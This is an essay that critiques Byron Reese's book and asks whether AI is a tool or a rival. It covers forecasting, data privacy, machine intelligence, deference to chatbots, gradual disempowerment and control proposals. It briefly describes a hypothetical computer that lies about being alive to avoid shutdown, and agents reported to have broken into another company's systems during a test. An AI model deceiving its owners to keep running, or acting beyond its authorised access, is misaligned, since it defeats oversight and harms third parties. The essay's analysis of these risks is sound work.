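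Elections and wars are harder to forecast than rain because there are few comparable cases to learn from. The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI models with "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in forecasting contests. It scores them by the average squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and somebody who always says 50 per cent gets 0.25. In October 2025 the superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model 0.101, and the institute projected that models would catch up around November 2026. An AI system built by the start-up Mantic had already come eighth among more than 500 entrants in a contest that summer. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the superforecasters may well have lost their lead.

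### What ChatGPT learned from

The models in these contests on world events are language models, which learn in a way that Reese's chapter on data doesn't anticipate. They repeatedly predict the next fragment of a text, and the text itself supplies the right answer, so this training needs no labels. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, three months after the book came out, but it had trained an earlier model, GPT-3, in 2020 on about 300 billion fragments, mostly from web pages and books. The data bottleneck was therefore already easing while Reese was describing it. People still did some labelling. For InstructGPT, ChatGPT's close predecessor, OpenAI had about forty contractors write sample answers and rank the model's attempts, but their tens of thousands of examples were a tiny amount next to the original text.

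Reese also describes writing as the genome of Agora, his name for humanity as one large organism. This idea fits language models much better than the digital mirror does. Reese asks who could read it all if people wrote down everything they knew, and a language model is a kind of answer. The comparison also holds for junk, such as Reese's example of *Gilligan's Island* episodes, because a model trained on the web takes in plenty of similar material.

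A mirror would record what happened, including the failures that nobody bothers to write up. Writing contains only what people chose to put down, including their mistakes, and the bunion cure is still missing. But writing also contains explanations and plans, which a location sensor can't pick up. More recent models also learn from a third source, practice on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. Sensors still matter for weather forecasts and self-driving cars, but the AI that most people now use extends their thinking by drawing on what other people have written, which is closer to the book's first act than to its third.

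### Anonymity and the state

Removing names from location data doesn't make it anonymous, although Reese writes that many phones broadcast their location "completely anonymously". *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), by Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues, studied fifteen months of records for 1.5 million phone users. The records gave only the hour and the nearest antenna, yet four random points were enough to single out 95 per cent of the people, and two were enough for more than half. Anybody who knows four places where a person has been, for example from social media posts, can probably find that person's trail and see where else they went. Making the data ten times coarser reduces the share of unique trails by only about a fifth.

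A traffic service could avoid much of this by deleting individual trails once it has calculated the speed on each road. But Reese wants the species-level brain to give people advice based on their own past actions, so it would have to keep a record of what each person did.

Reese expects people to demand all this recording without a Big Brother forcing it on them. He would like a spoon that can protect him from Salmonella and a toothbrush that can detect when he is coming down with a cold. But a spoon can test soup without saving the result, so wanting one doesn't commit anybody to a permanent, shared record of their meals. One person's consent also isn't enough, because somebody who logs every conversation also logs what everybody else said.

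Reese acknowledges the dangers, such as a state using the records to track down a dissident. In the interview, he said that some countries can define and punish misuse by law, but admitted that this wouldn't work in other parts of the world and that he had no easy answer for them. He said that preventing bad outcomes requires "eternal vigilance". In his summary of the book, he grants that much could go wrong but thinks the benefit is "probably worth it".

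Good laws at the time of collection may not be enough. Before the Second World War, Dutch officials kept a thorough, lawful population register that included people's religion. After Germany invaded in 1940, the occupiers used it to find Jews. About three-quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands were dead by the end of the war, a much higher share than in Belgium or France. Historians also give other reasons for the difference, but the register made the occupiers' search easier. People who collect data can't ensure that whoever controls it later will be careful with it. They can delete it or never collect it, but Reese wants a system in which nothing is ever forgotten.

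## Does it follow that AI is a tool and not a rival?

A tool informs or carries out people's decisions and has no aims that conflict with theirs, while a rival competes with people for control of events. Reese gives two reasons for calling computers tools. In the book, he argues that computers only process data and offer advice, which leaves people in charge. In interviews, he adds that no machine will ever have general intelligence, the ability to do the full range of human mental tasks, because people aren't machines. He could be wrong about general intelligence and still be right that computers will remain tools.

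### Are people machines?

On his podcast about AI, Reese used to ask guests whether general intelligence was possible, and nearly all said yes. In This Anthro Life's *The Fourth Age* (2020), an interview about his earlier book of that name, he put the figure at 95 per cent of more than a hundred guests. In October 2022 he told This Anthro Life that all but four had said people are machines. He sided with the four and called general intelligence "literally impossible" unless somebody can build mechanical people, but he acknowledged that this was a minority view.

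Whether people are machines is a different question from whether general intelligence is possible. Reese conflates the two because he thinks his guests' confidence about AI comes from their beliefs about people. In another podcast interview, Squirro's *The Fourth Age*, he estimated that only about a fifth of the public share the guests' view that people are machines.

He also argued there that if people are machines, somebody will eventually build a mechanical person, and if they are not, no machine can ever do what a person does. The first claim is plausible, at least as a claim about what is possible, but the second doesn't follow from it. A computer now does the job of the man who spent his life calculating digits of pi, without being anything like him. To rule out general intelligence in machines, Reese needs the further premise that general ability depends on whatever in people is not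 mechanical.

Reese offers little support for that premise. He told Squirro that a thermometer can measure temperature but can't feel warm, and that he has to think such experience is "wrapped up in intelligence". He doesn't name a mental task that a machine would fail because it felt nothing. He also points out that he is creative although none of his cells is. But if cells that aren't creative can produce a creative person, then a single transistor's lack of creativity isn't evidence about what billions of them can do together.

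In 2020 Reese gave a more practical reason for doubt, which was that nobody understands how the brain works, how it produces a mind, or why anybody is conscious. He cited OpenWorm, a project to simulate a nematode worm with 302 neurons, whose members weren't sure it could be done. He said they had been trying for 20 years, but the project began in 2011. This is good evidence that copying a brain is hard, but weaker evidence that nobody can build intelligence some other way, since Reese says that people now have forecasting machines they don't understand.

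The book's epilogue, on stories as the source of life's meaning, shows what Reese thinks is at stake. Explaining it to This Anthro Life, he contrasted two views of people: either they are bags of chemicals that bounce through a sequence of minutes and then die, or every life has worth and makes the universe different. He said, "You are a story," and tied this to the question of whether people are machines.

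It's a humane thought, but people's thoughts and feelings could be mechanical and still matter. A novel consists entirely of ink and paper, and it still has a plot. If neuroscientists one day explained every thought in mechanical terms, a parent's love for a child would matter just as much. Reese can hold the view in his epilogue whatever turns out to be true about machines.

### What machines have learned to do

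Reese said in 2020 that "AI" means two unrelated things, just as "pool" can mean a game or a place to swim. Narrow AI does one specific job, while general intelligence would do everything a person can, and he thought there was probably no link between them. His examples were fair at the time. He said that until recently he had never found a chatbot that could tell him whether a nickel or the sun was bigger. His Amazon and Google speakers gave different answers for the number of hours in a year because one used the calendar year and the other the solar year, and neither could ask which he meant. He doubted that the methods used to master board games would lead to a program that could write *Hamilton*.

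Language models have since closed much of that gap. One model can now answer both of Reese's questions, ask what he meant, write software and do research mathematics. *"Why would you ruin your career?"*, a Live Science article, reports that OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, and that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction.

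METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long tasks take a skilled person and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. For software tasks, this was about an hour in March 2025. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) puts the best public models at up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

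Proofs and programs are unusually easy to check, which makes them good training material, and a model that succeeds only half the time still fails often. These results don't show that any system can do everything a person can, but they make it hard to believe that broad mental ability needs a non-mechanical ingredient. As far as anybody knows, machines have no such ingredient, yet each year they do more of what Reese thought would require it.

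A machine's abilities don't settle whether it is conscious. Reese illustrated this in 2020 with the Chinese room, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. In Reese's version, a librarian who knows no Chinese receives questions on cards, follows instructions in a huge set of books, and copies out symbols that form witty answers in perfect Chinese. Reese said he could see both sides of whether the librarian understands Chinese. He also thought that if a machine one day says it is in pain, people should give it the benefit of the doubt.

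The librarian's understanding hardly matters, though, to whether AI is a rival. If the question on a card is how to win a war and the answer is a good plan, the plan will work just as well even if nobody in the room understood it.

### Reese after ChatGPT

Reese didn't change his mind about artificial general intelligence when ChatGPT arrived. In Ross Dawson's interview *Byron Reese on the human superorganism, collective intelligence, saving humanity* (December 2023), he said he still didn't believe it was possible. He added that all but three of his 118 guests had disagreed with him, and "I could be wrong". He had expressed similar uncertainty in 2020, when he said he didn't know that people aren't machines.

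Reese's expectations for AI that falls short of general intelligence did change. In an article for ChatGPT's first anniversary, Reese and Hurt (2023) added language models to his history of how life stores knowledge, as the step that would gather all of it into a single source. They granted that reliable answers were a promise and "not yet the reality", and urged prudence because every earlier step had brought disruption.

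Reese told Dawson that he loved AI, but "don't ask that thing to drive your car, or who you should marry". Yet in March 2024 he told This Anthro Life that records of other people's lives would soon inform every decision a person makes, presumably including whom to marry. Perhaps he trusts a record of what people did more than a summary of what they wrote. In the same interview he called language models "a fancy database" and worried that giving them names encourages people to mistake them for beings. The worry is reasonable, but the description understated what the models could do even then, and it's plainly wrong for a system that produces a proof nobody had written before.

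### Enhanced agency

The book's own argument doesn't depend on any of this. Reese writes that computers can only "manipulate ones and zeros in memory". He thinks their advice would give people "enhanced agency", because they would still decide for themselves but with better information. Even someone who ignored a suggestion would, in his view, be better off for having heard it. He makes the same point by comparison with a metal detector, and when he repeated the comparison in 2024, he added that people remain "the moral agents".

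The remark about ones and zeros is true, but it does little to show that AI is not a rival. A chess program also only manipulates ones and zeros, and it can still beat a human player. A rival needs ability and aims, but a system can have aims in the relevant sense without being conscious. It only has to keep choosing actions that lead to some result, and find another route when somebody blocks the first.

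Reese came close to saying this himself in 2020. He wondered what people would do if a computer said it was alive, and whether it might have worked out that saying so would get it left on. Such a computer would be deceiving its owners to keep running, whether or not it felt anything.

The metal detector is a fair comparison for a system that only makes suggestions, but an agent also acts. It can send emails, change code or spend money, so its owner may learn of a bad decision only after the agent has acted on it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test acted outside their instructions and broke into another company's computers.

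### When everyone follows the advice

Even a system that never acts can end up determining what people do if they stop checking its recommendations. The owner of a metal detector finds out within minutes whether there was a coin in the sand. But someone who moves to Tulsa on a computer's recommendation never sees the life they would have had in Denver, so they have little chance to learn when the computer is wrong.

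In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave measured how readily people defer to a chatbot. They gave 1,372 people puzzles whose tempting answer is wrong, and let them consult a chatbot they were free to ignore. Hidden instructions made the chatbot right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first experiment, people with the chatbot scored about 25 percentage points higher than people without it when it was right, and about 15 points lower when it was wrong. In a later experiment, the researchers paid for correct answers and told people how they had done, but wrong advice still lowered their scores.

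Puzzles in an experiment matter little to the people solving them, but *Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, studied real use. It searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones that risked distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 were severe cases, but these were more common when people asked about relationships and other personal matters. In some, Claude wrote a whole message to a partner or relative and the user seems to have sent it word for word. The researchers saw only the conversations, so they measured the potential for harm, not what happened afterwards. Still, even a rare problem affects many people when hundreds of millions use chatbots. Users also tended to rate the risky conversations more highly than others.

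By Reese's own account of meaning, taking a machine's advice is a loss even when the advice is good. If a life gets its meaning from the story a person makes of it, someone who sends their sister an apology written by a machine has let the machine write a small part of that story.

Institutions can also make advice hard to refuse. Once hospitals treat a computer's recommendation as standard practice, a surgeon who overrides it risks jail, like the nonconformist in Reese's example, while one who follows it is safe even if the patient dies. Reese partly recognizes this. In the 2022 interview he said that people can do something cold and put it beyond reproach by saying "that's what the data says".

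Jan Kulveit and colleagues extend this worry to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies and governments have served people fairly well partly because companies needed workers and customers, and states needed taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over more of this work, that need shrinks. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies, for example, has less reason to care what its citizens want, as is already true of some oil states. People can lose power this way without any AI system seeking it, because competition drives the process. A firm that keeps slower human managers loses business to one that doesn't.

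It isn't inevitable. People could still own the machines, tax them and vote on what they may do, and citizens with good AI advisers might defend their interests better than they do today. But giving each person the right to ignore the metal detector wouldn't be enough, because the pressure to follow it comes from other people following it.

### What do choices reveal?

Reese responds to the worry that a machine would impose its own values by saying that people could tell the system their values and also let it learn them from their actions. But a few paragraphs earlier he says our descendants will see us as "drunken sailors on shore leave", making capricious decisions based on bad reasoning and anecdotes. If our choices are that poor, they are an unreliable guide to what we value.

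In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed how serious this problem is. They treat behaviour as the result of two unknowns, a person's values and the way the person turns values into choices. A person who always picks the option their values rank highest behaves exactly like a person with the opposite values who always picks the option those values rank lowest. A person with no values who happened to have the same habits would also behave this way.

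A man who buys cigarettes every day may value smoking and be choosing well, or he may want to quit and keep failing. A record of his purchases fits both explanations, and a longer record of the same purchases doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't settle the question either. Absurd explanations, such as that the man always does the opposite of what he wants, are about as simple as any. The true one is probably more complicated because it includes all his human quirks.

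People still understand one another because they make assumptions about what humans want and what mistakes they make. They can guess, for example, that a smoker who has thrown away three packs and bought a fourth probably wants to quit. A computer could use such assumptions too, but somebody has to choose them, and they go beyond the data. Asking people also helps, as it did in the Dutch contest to predict births. Reese's suggestion that people state their own values is therefore better than his suggestion that the system infer them.

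If the system works as well as Reese hopes, another problem arises. Once people mostly follow its suggestions, their actions partly reflect those suggestions, so a system that kept learning from those actions would be learning partly from its own advice.

### Keeping AI a tool

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a stronger case for the tool view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), without relying on any claim about souls or consciousness. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers before electric motors paid off. They expect AI to spread through the economy similarly slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, which would give people time to find problems and respond.

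They also distinguish ability from power. Even a very capable system can act only through the access people give it, and engineers already know many ways to limit dangerous machinery, such as restricted permissions, monitoring and automatic cut-offs. They expect much human work to consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it. They use "normal technology" to describe AI as it is, predict its near future and recommend how to treat it.

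Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendation to restrict AI's permissions and monitor it holds up better than their predictions. They expected that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, but models have since come close to the best human forecasters or passed them. Software companies can adopt a new model in an afternoon, so they don't face the delays that factory owners faced with electricity. Even if AI spreads much faster than electricity did, restricted permissions and monitoring remain sensible and arguably become more urgent. This version of the tool view is also more demanding than Reese's, because AI stays under control only if people keep working to control it.

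In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose building the distinction into the machine with a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict but have no goals of its own. One part would generate theories about the world from data, and another would use them to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. The system could help researchers choose experiments. It could also estimate the chance that another AI agent's next action would cause serious harm, and block the action if that chance was above a limit people had set. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea.

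This is very close to the computer in Reese's third act, a machine that makes predictions and leaves decisions to people. Reese thinks computers are like this by nature, whereas Bengio and colleagues think somebody has to design them this way, despite strong commercial pressure to build agents. Their design would also be easy to undo. Anybody with a good enough predictor could ask it which action was most likely to make them rich, write a short program to carry out the answer, and repeat.
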